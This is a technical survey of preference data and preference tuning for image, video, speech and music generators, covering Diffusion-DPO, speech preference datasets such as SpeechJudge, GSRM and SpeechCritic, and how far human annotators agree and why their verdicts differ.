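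VA-Judger, the reward model trained on this data, picked the preferred clip in 66.0% of hard test pairs from familiar generators and 63.4% of pairs from commercial generators absent from its training data. On the commercial pairs, VideoAlign's reward model, which could not take sound into account, was right 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing. CLAP, which measures only how well the sound matches the prompt, outperformed VA-Judger on those pairs with 66.2%, but scored only 52.0% on the hard pairs from familiar generators. Sound may therefore distinguish commercial generators from each other more than it distinguishes two clips from the same generator.

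### From one choice to many denoising steps

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which cannot readily compute the probabilities that DPO needs. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps until a picture remains. Many different paths can lead to the same picture, and computing its exact probability would require adding up the probabilities of all of them. Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023, which works around this problem.

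The method builds on how diffusion models learn in the first place. Training takes a finished picture *y*, picks a step *t* at random, and mixes in a known amount of noise ε to make a noisy picture *y<sub>t</sub>*. The network then estimates the noise, and the squared difference between the estimate and the real noise is its error. Diffusion-DPO compares this error with that of the reference model:

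$$d(y) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t, t, x)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(y_t, t, x)\|^2$$

Here ε<sub>ref</sub> and ε<sub>θ</sub> are the noise estimates of the reference model and the model in training, and *x* is the prompt. If *d*(*y*) is positive, the model has become better than the reference at recovering that picture. The loss, as Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, write it in slightly different notation, is:

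$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, T\, \omega(\lambda_t)\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

*T* is the number of steps, and ω(λ<sub>t</sub>) is a weight that depends on how noisy step *t* is. The formula has the same form as ordinary DPO, with *d* in place of the change in log probability.

Wallace and colleagues derive it by treating the whole path from noise to picture as the response. The log probability of a path is a sum over its steps, and ordinary DPO would need the complete sums for both paths at once. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages, avoids this by giving an upper limit on the loss that is an average over single steps. Training can then lower this limit using one random step at a time. A preference dataset contains only the finished pictures,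 so the method approximates the missing paths by adding noise to the pictures. Because the noise follows a bell curve, the log probability of a step reduces to a squared error.

Suppose the reference model's error is 0.30 on the noisy chosen picture and 0.25 on the rejected one, and training changes these to 0.28 and 0.26. Then *d* is 0.02 for the chosen picture and −0.01 for the rejected one, a gap of 0.03. If the terms in front of the bracket multiply to 50, the loss is 0.20, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss can also fall when the error rises on both pictures, as long as it rises more on the rejected one.

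One weakness is that the same label applies at every step. A picture may have lost because of a deformed hand, yet training also pushes the model away from its composition, even if that was the better of the two. Early steps also show little of the final quality. When Xu and colleagues used their reward model to score unfinished pictures over 40 steps, the scores did not separate good pictures from bad before step 15, and generally did so only after step 30. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, reports that giving steps their own preference signals improves results.

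Many newer generators use rectified flow, in which the network predicts the direction from the picture to the noise instead of the noise itself. Liu and colleagues derived the corresponding loss and found that β should, in theory, shrink toward zero at the noisiest steps. In practice, keeping β constant worked better, because shrinking it weakened the reference model's constraint so much that their videos developed visual faults.

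### Results of tuning on these datasets

Wallace and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and SDXL (2023), with encouraging early results. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) then applied Diffusion-DPO to two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3. In a test on 128 prompts, human voters preferred the tuned versions, whose pictures were generally more attractive and had better spelling.

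*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares several ways of tuning SDXL, including its own method, DMPO. These are the average scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| SDXL version | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.2203 | 0.2661 | 0.511 | 5.989 |
| Trained to imitate chosen pictures | 0.2224 | 0.2675 | 0.583 | 5.924 |
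| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2256 | 0.2709 | 0.758 | 5.989 |
| DMPO | 0.2264 | 0.2730 | 0.856 | 5.942 |

A higher PickScore is weak evidence of improvement, because PickScore was trained on the same users' choices as the tuned models. The rise in ImageReward is more convincing, since that reward model was trained on different annotators' judgments. In a user study, people also preferred DMPO's images to those from the other methods.

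Training models to imitate the chosen pictures helped much less than training them on the contrast between chosen and rejected ones. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) even found that imitation made SDXL worse, probably because SDXL could already produce better pictures than those in Pick-a-Pic.

Work in 2026 has mostly introduced new training methods while reusing existing preference data. Hu and colleagues question the Bradley–Terry model because it cannot represent circular preferences. Their method has the image generator compete against its own previous version, and it beat existing preference-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. *FestDPO* adapts DPO to generators that produce a picture in only a few steps and may therefore have no denoising path to compare. It draws a batch of pictures from the model and estimates the probability of the chosen picture from how closely the batch resembles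 it. Human judges rated its pictures above those of two competing methods. Both papers used Pick-a-Pic to tune models that are years old, so neither shows how much this data would improve a current commercial generator.

For video, Liu and colleagues found that their version of DPO worked better than either imitation or giving high-scoring videos more weight in training. Huang and colleagues used VA-Judger to tune LTX-2, an open model from 2026 that generates video with sound. LTX-2 made eight clips for each prompt, VA-Judger compared all 28 pairs, and reinforcement learning steered the model toward the clips with the best average scores. Twenty people then chose among three versions of the model on 200 prompts. They picked the version tuned with VA-Judger 62.3% of the time, the version tuned with a mixture of automatic metrics 27.6% of the time, and the untuned version 10.1% of the time.

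This is a large gain from fewer than 14,000 comparisons. However, tuning may have worsened synchronization, because an automatic measure of the timing mismatch between sound and picture rose from 0.430 in the untuned model to 0.592. Either people cared more about the other improvements, or the measure is a poor guide to what they notice. On VA-Judger's test pairs, the measure had identified the preferred clip only 56% of the time.

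## What preference data are collected for speech and other audio?

Preference data for speech grew out of listening tests, which speech researchers ran long before anyone tuned a model on preferences. Listeners judge how natural a recording sounds, how accurately its words match the text, or how well it matches a particular voice or emotion.

### From listening tests to pairs

A common listening test produces a mean opinion score (MOS), the average of several listeners' ratings of one recording, usually from 1 to 5. In a comparative test, listeners hear two recordings and say which is better and by how much, for example from −2 to 2. These tests can have strict rules. *VoiceCraft* (2024), which describes a model for generating and editing speech, asked listeners to wear headsets and unlocked the answer buttons only after the audio had played to the end. It also showed in bold the words that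 might differ between two recordings.

Public datasets of opinion scores are much more common than datasets of comparisons, so researchers often convert one into the other. The simplest rule makes the recording with the higher average the chosen response. Shi, Ai and Ling (2025), in *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment*, applied this rule to 7,106 English recordings, each with ratings from eight listeners. Their model predicts a score for each recording and turns the two scores, *a* and *b*, into a preference between −1 and 1:

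$$p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}} - 1$$

This is the Bradley–Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Predicted scores of 4.2 and 3.7 give a preference of 0.24, and scores of 4.2 and 1.5 give 0.87. The training label is 1 in both cases because it records only which average was higher.

The two recordings in a converted pair need not contain the same words. Shi and colleagues made 4,829 training pairs with matching words by transcribing the recordings automatically and grouping those with the same text. They made another 15,225 pairs without matching the words, by taking one random recording from each system in every possible pairing of 175 speech systems. When the model learned from preference labels alone, the mismatched pairs worked better, even for judging matched ones (78.0% accuracy against 75.0%), probably because there were three times as many and they were more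 varied. However, mismatched pairs can train only a reward model, not a generator through DPO.

Converted pairs are least reliable when the scores are close. If individual ratings typically fall about a point from a recording's true average, the gap between two averages of eight ratings has a standard error of 0.5, and a pair with scores of 3.9 and 3.6 has roughly a one-in-four chance of getting the wrong label. Fan and Williamson found that their model's errors on converted pairs were concentrated at small gaps and that quite different models made nearly the same errors, which suggests that the errors came from the labels. They also made pairs with almost certain labels by adding measured amounts of background noise to clean speech and marking the cleaner recording as preferred. Their model got 96.3% of these right when both recordings contained the same words, but noise is much easier to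 judge than naturalness.

### Why audio data are scarce

The 2025 review by Broukhim, Shen and colleagues found only 30 relevant papers among about 500. It probably missed some, because its search terms left out the word "speech", which had brought in too many irrelevant results. Even so, the 30 papers show how little preference data was available. Half of them were about recognizing or analyzing emotion, and only nine were about generating audio. Six datasets contained direct comparisons of recordings. The four public ones served other purposes, such as recognizing emotion in songs, and the one built for tuning a music generator was private.

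One reason for the shortage is that listening is slow. People can skim two paragraphs side by side, but they have to hear two recordings one after the other. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly found that people took an average of 136 seconds to judge a pair of answers they heard and 79 seconds to judge a pair they read.

Three newer projects asked people to judge modern synthetic speech. Zhang and colleagues asked which of two readings of a text sounded more natural. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) had experts rate conversations. Huo and colleagues asked listeners to compare Japanese or Spanish versions of an English line.

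| | SpeechJudge | GSRM | SpeechCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recordings** | Texts read in an imitated voice | Synthetic conversations, about 49 seconds each | Japanese and Spanish versions of English lines |
| **Judgment** | Accuracy of each recording, then which is more natural | Ratings of overall human-likeness and six qualities | Which is better overall and on each of five qualities |
| **Size** | 99,000 pairs | 6,579 conversations, plus 490 for testing | 605 Japanese and 614 Spanish comparisons |
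| **Annotators per item** | 2 or 3 | 6.8 on average | Usually 3 |

### SpeechJudge

Zhang and colleagues used six speech generators, including CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and MaskGCT. The generators imitated ordinary, emotional, accented and whispered voices, as well as those of video game characters. The texts were in Chinese, English or a mixture of the two. Some pairs contained speech from two different generators, and others contained two outputs from the same one.

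The team hired 69 annotators from a Chinese annotation company for two months and valued their work at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per judgment. Because annotators judged accuracy separately, the team instructed them to ignore a few wrong words when judging naturalness, unless the errors spoiled the listening experience.

Asking two questions did not fully separate intelligibility from naturalness. When one recording was much easier to understand, people tended to call it more natural. The team therefore kept only pairs whose word error rates differed by less than 12 percentage points. Removing ties had left 79,000 pairs, and this filter reduced them to 44,000, of which 42,000 became training data.

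The filter also helps explain why word error rate predicted naturalness poorly in the team's test. The test pairs came from the filtered data, which excludes the pairs whose error rates differ most.

Two people judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. Annotators could choose either recording or a tie, and all of a pair's annotators agreed on 51.5% of pairs. Another 17.2% were near agreements, such as two votes for one recording and one for a tie. Because most of the unanimous pairs had only two annotators, 51.5% is close to the rate at which any two people agreed. Agreement was lower on the expressive voices.

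The team trained two reward models on the 42,000 pairs, both starting from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio. The first is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, and the second writes out its reasoning before it scores the two recordings. For the second, the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge every pair and give reasons. The second model was first trained to imitate the 25,000 explanations whose verdicts matched the annotators'. It was then trained on the other 17,000 pairs through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for matching the human choice.

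| Judge | Accuracy on 1,000 test pairs |
|---|---|
| UTMOS, an automatic predictor of opinion scores | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without training on the dataset | 69.1% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 72.7% |
| Reasoning reward model | 77.2% |
| Reasoning reward model, majority of ten attempts | 79.4% |

The test contains only pairs on which every annotator chose the same winner, so accuracy on ordinary pairs would probably be lower.

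Zhang and colleagues also used their small speech generator to test the quality of preference labels. INTP, an earlier dataset, contains pairs meant to make speech more intelligible. DPO on INTP's own labels raised the share of accurately read texts from 84% to 87% and naturalness by 0.18 points. When the team relabeled the same pairs with the reasoning reward model, accuracy reached 91% and the naturalness gain was 0.21. The new labels may well be better, but the judges heard only 70 recordings from each version, and the difference in naturalness is well within the margin of error.

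### Rating whole conversations

A voice can sound fine when reading one sentence but wrong in conversation, for example because it is too cheerful or pauses in the wrong places. Shen and colleagues at Meta therefore had annotators rate synthetic conversations. The annotators judged overall human-likeness, expressiveness, the fit between expression and context, intonation, pacing, mispronunciation, and sounds such as breaths and "um". The paper reports 31,000 ratings in total, which is consistent with counting only the 4,579 training conversations.

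To check consistency, the team randomly split each recording's raters into two groups and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' average human-likeness scores. Their reward model, GSRM, first describes the pitch, loudness and length of the vowels in a recording, then reasons to a score. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human averages on 490 conversations from a speech model not represented in GSRM's training data.

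Shen and colleagues overstate how close GSRM comes to human consistency by treating 0.53 as an upper limit. The 0.53 comes from comparing two half-sized groups of raters, while GSRM's scores are compared with the less noisy average of the whole group. By the standard formula for averaging raters, a perfect predictor would reach about 0.83.

Tuning one of Meta's conversational speech models with GSRM on 9,200 spoken prompts still produced a large improvement. Human raters found the tuned model more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original in 12%. They also preferred the tuned model's tone, intonation and pacing. Pacing improved least, with raters preferring the tuned model in 60% of comparisons and the original in 10%, and rating the rest as ties. The result doesn't show how much the human ratings contributed, because the reward also included scores for the wording of the answers, which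 GSRM had learned to give from AI labels.

### Judging each quality separately

For *SpeechCritic*, Huo and colleagues at Netflix had listeners compare two versions of a line in another language against the English original. Listeners judged the match in voice, emotion and timing, as well as pronunciation and technical faults. The better version depends on the original, so a more emotional version should lose if the English speaker was calm.

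In the Japanese test data, most listeners called a tie on technical faults in 88% of comparisons but on emotion in only 25%, so the recordings differed more often in emotion than in technical faults. A single naturalness score would not show that difference.

The team also tested which automatic measures matched the listeners' verdicts on each quality. They scored each measure by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the three possible verdicts (one recording, the other or a tie) equally, and compared it with a baseline that used only the frequency of each verdict.

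| Quality | Best automatic measure | Baseline | With the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Differences in length and rhythm | 18.6 | 54.7 |
| Pronunciation | Errors in an automatic transcript | 26.7 | 50.6 |
| Emotion | Difference in emotional intensity | 19.2 | 36.0 |
| Voice | Similarity of the two voices | 20.9 | 29.1 |
| Technical faults | None that helped | – | – |

Huo and colleagues gave the useful measurements to Gemini 3.1 Pro as hints while it labeled more than 10,000 further comparisons. The hints raised its agreement with listeners on the separate qualities by 6.3 points but did not detectably change its choice of overall winner. A small judge model trained on these AI labels and then refined with reinforcement learning picked the listeners' overall favorite 73.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 85.9% when all three listeners agreed and 56.9% when they split two to one.

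### Pairs that no one has listened to

Many projects use automatic measures instead of listeners to choose the preferred sample. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) generates several readings of each text, then scores each one with a weighted sum of intelligibility, sound quality, similarity to the target voice and duration. This costs less than paying listeners, but the weights are the researchers' guess at what listeners care about.

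SpeechAlign, a 2024 method that Broukhim, Shen and colleagues describe, treats real speech as the chosen response and synthetic speech as the rejected one. The generator improved through three rounds of DPO, but a fourth made it worse.

Automatic measures can improve while other qualities suffer. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a model on INTP, its word error rate fell from 11.7% to 9.2%, and an automatic measure of voice similarity barely changed. But listeners thought the tuned model matched the target voice less well in 32.9% of comparisons and better in 24.3%. Automatic similarity scores also diverged from listeners' judgments in *LatinX* (2025), which tuned a multilingual speech generator with DPO. Listeners strongly preferred the LatinX system.

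Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis*, built pairs to teach a Mandarin speech generator to laugh, cough and sigh on cue. The generator read each text eight times. A speech recognizer then transcribed both the words and the non-verbal sounds, and the attempts with the lowest and highest error rates became the chosen and rejected responses. The error rate is:

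$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{total cost of the mistakes}}{\text{total cost of everything in the correct transcript}}$$

A wrong, missing or extra syllable counts as 1 error, and a mistake in a non-verbal sound counts as *w* errors. Suppose a sentence has ten syllables and a laugh, and the generator leaves out the laugh. The error rate is 1/11 (9%) if *w* = 1 and 10/20 (50%) if *w* = 10, so the higher weight makes an attempt that includes the laugh much more likely to win.

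On a test with several non-verbal sounds per sentence, DPO with *w* = 1 cut the automatically measured error rate for these sounds to 28.4%, from 35.6% for a model trained only to imitate real recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the speech as more natural, at 2.92 out of 5 against 2.37. Human listeners noticed little of this improvement. When 11 volunteers compared a DPO-tuned model with the imitation model, they found the tuned model more natural in 34.5% of judgments and the imitation model more natural in 34.9%. They found the tuned model's non-verbal sounds more accurate in 17.4% of judgments and the imitation model's in 14.0%, with ties making up the rest.

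This approach had two other weaknesses in the experiment. First, neither the imitation model nor a tuned one produced a cry that the recognizer could detect in 50 attempts. If none of the eight readings contains a recognizable cry, there is no good example to choose. Second, using real recordings as the chosen responses, as SpeechAlign did, gave an error rate of 93% with DPO alone. Adding an imitation loss reduced this to 9%, but pairs made entirely from the generator's own attempts gave 2.6%.

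### Music and sound effects

*MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin et al., 2024) collected 300,000 pairwise preferences through a web interface and used them to train a reward model for tuning MusicLM, Google's music generator. It also tested automatic rewards for sound quality and for how well the music matched its description. Each approach improved on the original model, and combining them worked best. The paper's analysis suggests that users' choices contained information that neither automatic reward captured, which makes sense because a clear recording that fits its description can still be dull.

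Differences in musical taste also make the labels noisier. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues report that annotators agreed on only about 60% of the music comparisons, compared with about 75% for text summaries. The dataset is private, so other researchers cannot study the disagreements.

A model that generates sound effects has to include every event in the prompt and time them correctly, such as a cat meowing while a car drives past. Tango 2, a 2024 sound generator, was trained on automatically built pairs in which the rejected recording was meant to miss an event or put events in the wrong order. For BATON, also from 2024, people accepted, rejected or skipped each recording. Pairs like Tango 2's work well for teaching a model to follow the prompt, but they don't show which of two correct recordings people would prefer.

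### Can text preferences be reused for speech?

Voice assistants also need preference data on the content of their answers. Since text datasets already contain many judgments of answers, a developer can convert the answers to synthetic speech and keep the original labels. *SageLM* (2025) did this with UltraFeedback, a text dataset with AI ratings, after removing math, code and multilingual prompts. *AudioJudge* (2025) converted Arena conversations on the assumption that some suit both reading and listening.

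*Same Words, Different Judgments* tested whether preference labels for text also hold for speech. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two answers, and converted the answers to synthetic speech. One group of participants read the answers and another heard them. Each person judged 20 pairs, rating both answers from 1 to 100 and then choosing one or declaring a tie. After exclusions, 94 people remained, which gave about nine ratings per answer in each group.

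The same answer had the higher average rating in both groups for only 53 of the 100 prompts, when chance would give 50. Some of the mismatches must be noise, because many pairs were close and agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear winners. But noise doesn't explain all of them, because a statistical test showed that hearing the answers shifted preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with no overall shift in one direction. The winner changed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation, compared with 35% of those that stood on their own.

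The two groups also seemed to look for different things. In their written reasons, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail". Both groups rated longer answers higher, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, who, unlike listeners, can see how long an answer is and skim the dull parts.

The second answer in a pair tended to get a rating a few points higher than the first, whether people read or heard it. Showing two texts side by side can reduce this recency effect, but recordings have to be heard one after the other. In this study, listeners went back to the first answer after hearing the second in only 23% of trials. A developer can vary the order so that the effect averages out across listeners, but in a dataset with one judgment per pair, the effect will still distort individual judgments.

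Listeners also chose winners by smaller margins than readers did, with an average gap of 28 points between their ratings of the two answers, compared with 42 for readers. If a developer counts only gaps above a fixed cutoff as preferences, a cutoff chosen for text would turn many real audio preferences into ties.

### How many listeners are enough?

The same study shows how much reliability improves with more raters. If the intraclass correlation for one rater is ρ, the value for the average of *k* raters is:

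$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Starting from the study's single-rater values, this gives:

| Raters per answer | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

By a common convention, reliability values above 0.5 are moderate and values above 0.75 are good. By this standard, three or four raters are enough for moderate reliability, and about nine are enough for good reliability in audio. The differences between audio and text could be due to chance.

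These figures overstate how reliably people pick a winner. They measure agreement about individual answers, and some of that agreement arises because some prompts get better answers than others. This doesn't help people choose between two answers to the same prompt. When AI ratings of the two answers were far apart, a single person's ratings picked the same winner as the full group on 76% to 78% of prompts. When the AI ratings were close, the figure was 49% to 52%, no better than guessing. Extra listeners are therefore most useful on close pairs.

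### Answers written to be heard

The mismatch between readers and listeners applies to synthetic voices reading text that language models wrote for reading on a page. The main experiment used one neutral voice, and all the participants were in the US. In follow-up tests, a more expressive voice narrowed the gap between listeners and readers in how large a difference they needed before declaring a winner by about 61%. That voice also differed in speed and other ways, so expressiveness may not be the cause. Natural speech, with its hesitations and changes of tone, could produce different preferences.

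Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, adapted the text of language models' answers to speech. They first wrote instructions for the models to follow, but doubted that any set of rules would fit every question and listener. They therefore generated 20,000 pairs of answers, varying the models and instructions so that some answers would suit speech better than others. Annotators heard the answers in a synthetic voice and chose between them. People disliked wordiness more when listening than when reading, yet they preferred the best tuned model's answers to the original model's even though they were longer. This suggests that simply shortening every answer would miss part of what makes an answer work in speech.

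*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) translates these English preferences into Japanese and uses a synthetic voice to read the prompts aloud. It tests the tuned model against both written-style and speech-style reference answers to check whether speaking better makes the model worse at following instructions. But the annotators chose between English answers, and Japanese listeners might have chosen differently, since a sentence that is easy to follow by ear in English may be hard to follow in Japanese translation.

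## How far do annotators agree, and why do they differ?

Two people comparing the same responses typically agree 60% to 75% of the time. They may disagree because one was careless, because their tastes differ, or because the responses are about equally good, but the recorded label looks the same in every case.

### Agreement figures

Published figures vary much more than this, because researchers measure agreement in different ways. Three papers add text data to the datasets from earlier sections. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, three annotators chose among four verdicts. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual judgments behind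 MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including contested pairs that HelpSteer2 had left out.

| Data | Annotators per item | Ties | Removed beforehand | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 3 experts | Few or none | Nothing | 71.4% between two experts, 57.8% unanimous, Fleiss' kappa 0.43 |
| *SocialArena* | 3 | Four possible verdicts | Nothing | 39.2% unanimous |
| MultiPref (text) | 4 | Allowed | Nothing | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
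| HelpSteer2 (text) | 3–5 | Equal ratings count as ties | Nothing | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (text) | 3–5 | Not allowed | Outlying ratings and the most contested pairs | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
| HPDv3 (images) | 9–19 | Not allowed | Candidates who failed a test | 76.5% on average |
| Chinese paintings | 5 experts | Allowed | Nothing | 42.4% unanimous, Fleiss' kappa 0.37 |
| SpeechJudge (speech) | 2 or 3 | Allowed | Nothing | 51.5% unanimous |
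| Spoken answers, rated 1–100 | About 9 | Not applicable | People who failed an attention check | Krippendorff's alpha 0.32 |

Agreement on the same judgments of research reports is 71.4% when measured between pairs of experts and 57.8% when measured by unanimous verdicts. Unanimity also becomes rarer as the number of annotators grows, so it was harder for the five painting experts to reach than for SpeechJudge's two or three listeners.

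Agreement rates also depend on the number of options. Any two of *SocialArena*'s annotators agreed about 57% of the time, well below 71.4%, but they had four verdicts to choose from instead of two. If all verdicts are equally likely, chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. After correction for chance, the two results are almost identical, at 0.42 and 0.43.

Chance correction can also mislead. For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of situations written for the test. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Kappa was still 0, because the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%. With only one rejection between them, the result doesn't show whether the two could agree on which pairs were bad.

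Even the way researchers code annotators' judgments can change the measured agreement. Broukhim and colleagues calculated an alpha of 0.32 from listeners' ratings but only 0.01 from their raw choices of A or B. The team had varied which answer came first, so two listeners who preferred the same answer could have opposite labels.

### How reliable is one annotator?

Suppose one response in each pair really is better, and two annotators each pick it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is:

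$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

At 63% agreement, the figure for HH-RLHF, *p* is about 0.755. Each annotator therefore picks the better response about three-quarters of the time. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.85$$

With five annotators, the figure is about 90%.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard. If instead the better response were obvious in 26% of pairs and the rest were coin tosses, two annotators would still agree 63% of the time (26% plus half of 74%), but a majority of three would be no more reliable than one person. Three annotators would be unanimous 44.5% of the time in both cases, so telling the cases apart takes at least four annotators per pair, or repeated judgments by the same person. Real datasets probably fall between the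 two.

Annotators can also share a bias, such as the preference for the second answer that Broukhim and colleagues found. If ten people see the answers in the same order, a majority vote won't remove this bias. It also won't reveal a false claim that none of them checked.

A reward model may be able to match an expert more often than two experts match each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports 71.4% agreement between experts. By the same arithmetic, if all pairs were equally hard, a model that always found the better report would match a single expert about 83% of the time, because only the expert would make mistakes. The paper instead treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any model trained on the experts' labels, a common assumption that would be right if every disagreement came from a pair where experts were equally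 likely to choose either report.

### Why verdicts differ

Some annotators don't pay attention. Broukhim and colleagues began each session with a pair of answers, one of which was nonsense. Of the 106 participants, 12 preferred the nonsense answer.

In other cases, the annotators are careful but the responses are close. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two responses before choosing. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, which suggests that careful reading improves agreement. Those who disagreed were more likely to have switched between the responses at least twice, which looks more like indecision than carelessness.

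Annotators may also understand the task differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. People also use rating scales differently, as the painting experts studied by Zhao and colleagues did. But when the paintings were ranked by each expert's ratings, the rankings had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.87 with the group's ranking, so the experts agreed more about which paintings were better than about what scores to give them.

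Tastes and values matter more on some subjects than on others. For the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

To study why annotators differ, Li, Mire and colleagues (*PluriHarms*, 2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI model. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings on average, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact. Features of the requests explained 27%. Most of the variation was between requests, which limits how much traits could explain, but knowing an annotator's background would still not help much in predicting that person's rating.

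Finally, an annotator may have no settled preference and pick a response only because the task requires a choice. The simplest way to detect this is to ask the same person again. People who change their answers may have been careless, been torn between close responses or had no settled preference. If two people disagree and each gives the same answer again, they probably differ in taste, values or how they understand the question.

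### The causes in *Diverging Preferences*

Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement by reading contested pairs. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses, unless all the judgments were ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

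The researchers then sorted samples of contested pairs by the cause of the disagreement. A disagreement could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
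| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear prompt | Which of two valid readings to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether the request is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Answer or refusal | Whether to comply at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capability | Whether the model should attempt the task | 4% | 4% |

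Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table is good evidence that annotators often face choices on which reasonable people could differ, but weaker evidence that they hold stable views on those choices. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses without asking the annotators, and their own agreement on the causes was moderate (kappa of 0.58 to 0.59). Most pairs of responses also differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. An annotator who doesn't care about length might pick the longer response one day and the shorter one the next.

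### Do the labels record real preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats each label as a measure of a preference the annotator already had. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels don't measure such a preference. Since the 1960s, survey researchers have found that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. On some political issues, people asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore want developers to check whether answers are stable before deciding how to combine them.

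They tested this on two existing datasets by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. To measure similarity, they used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and computed the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They counted a person's two scores as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale.

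| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| **What people scored** | Responses | How harmful a request is |
| **Minimum similarity of prompts** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Inconsistent pairs** | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| **Median annotator's inconsistency rate** | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates show unstable preferences only if similar prompts deserve similar scores, and often they don't. Li and colleagues built PluriHarms by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so similarly worded requests can differ in harm by design. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judge that four of those pairs differ in substance. In one of these four, the first request is about how a school records grades and the second is about what personal details the school holds on its pupils. People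 rated the second about 23 points more harmful, which seems sensible.

The other three pairs are a fairer test. A person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise reactor power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. That difference is hard to defend, though the wording may matter even here, since the average score was also 15 points lower for the second version.

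In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different answers, as PRISM asked them to. The paper's appendix also reports a much higher inconsistency rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, and does not reconcile it with the 19.9%. The larger set probably includes many pairs with the same prompt but different answers, because participants scored up to four answers to each opening prompt.

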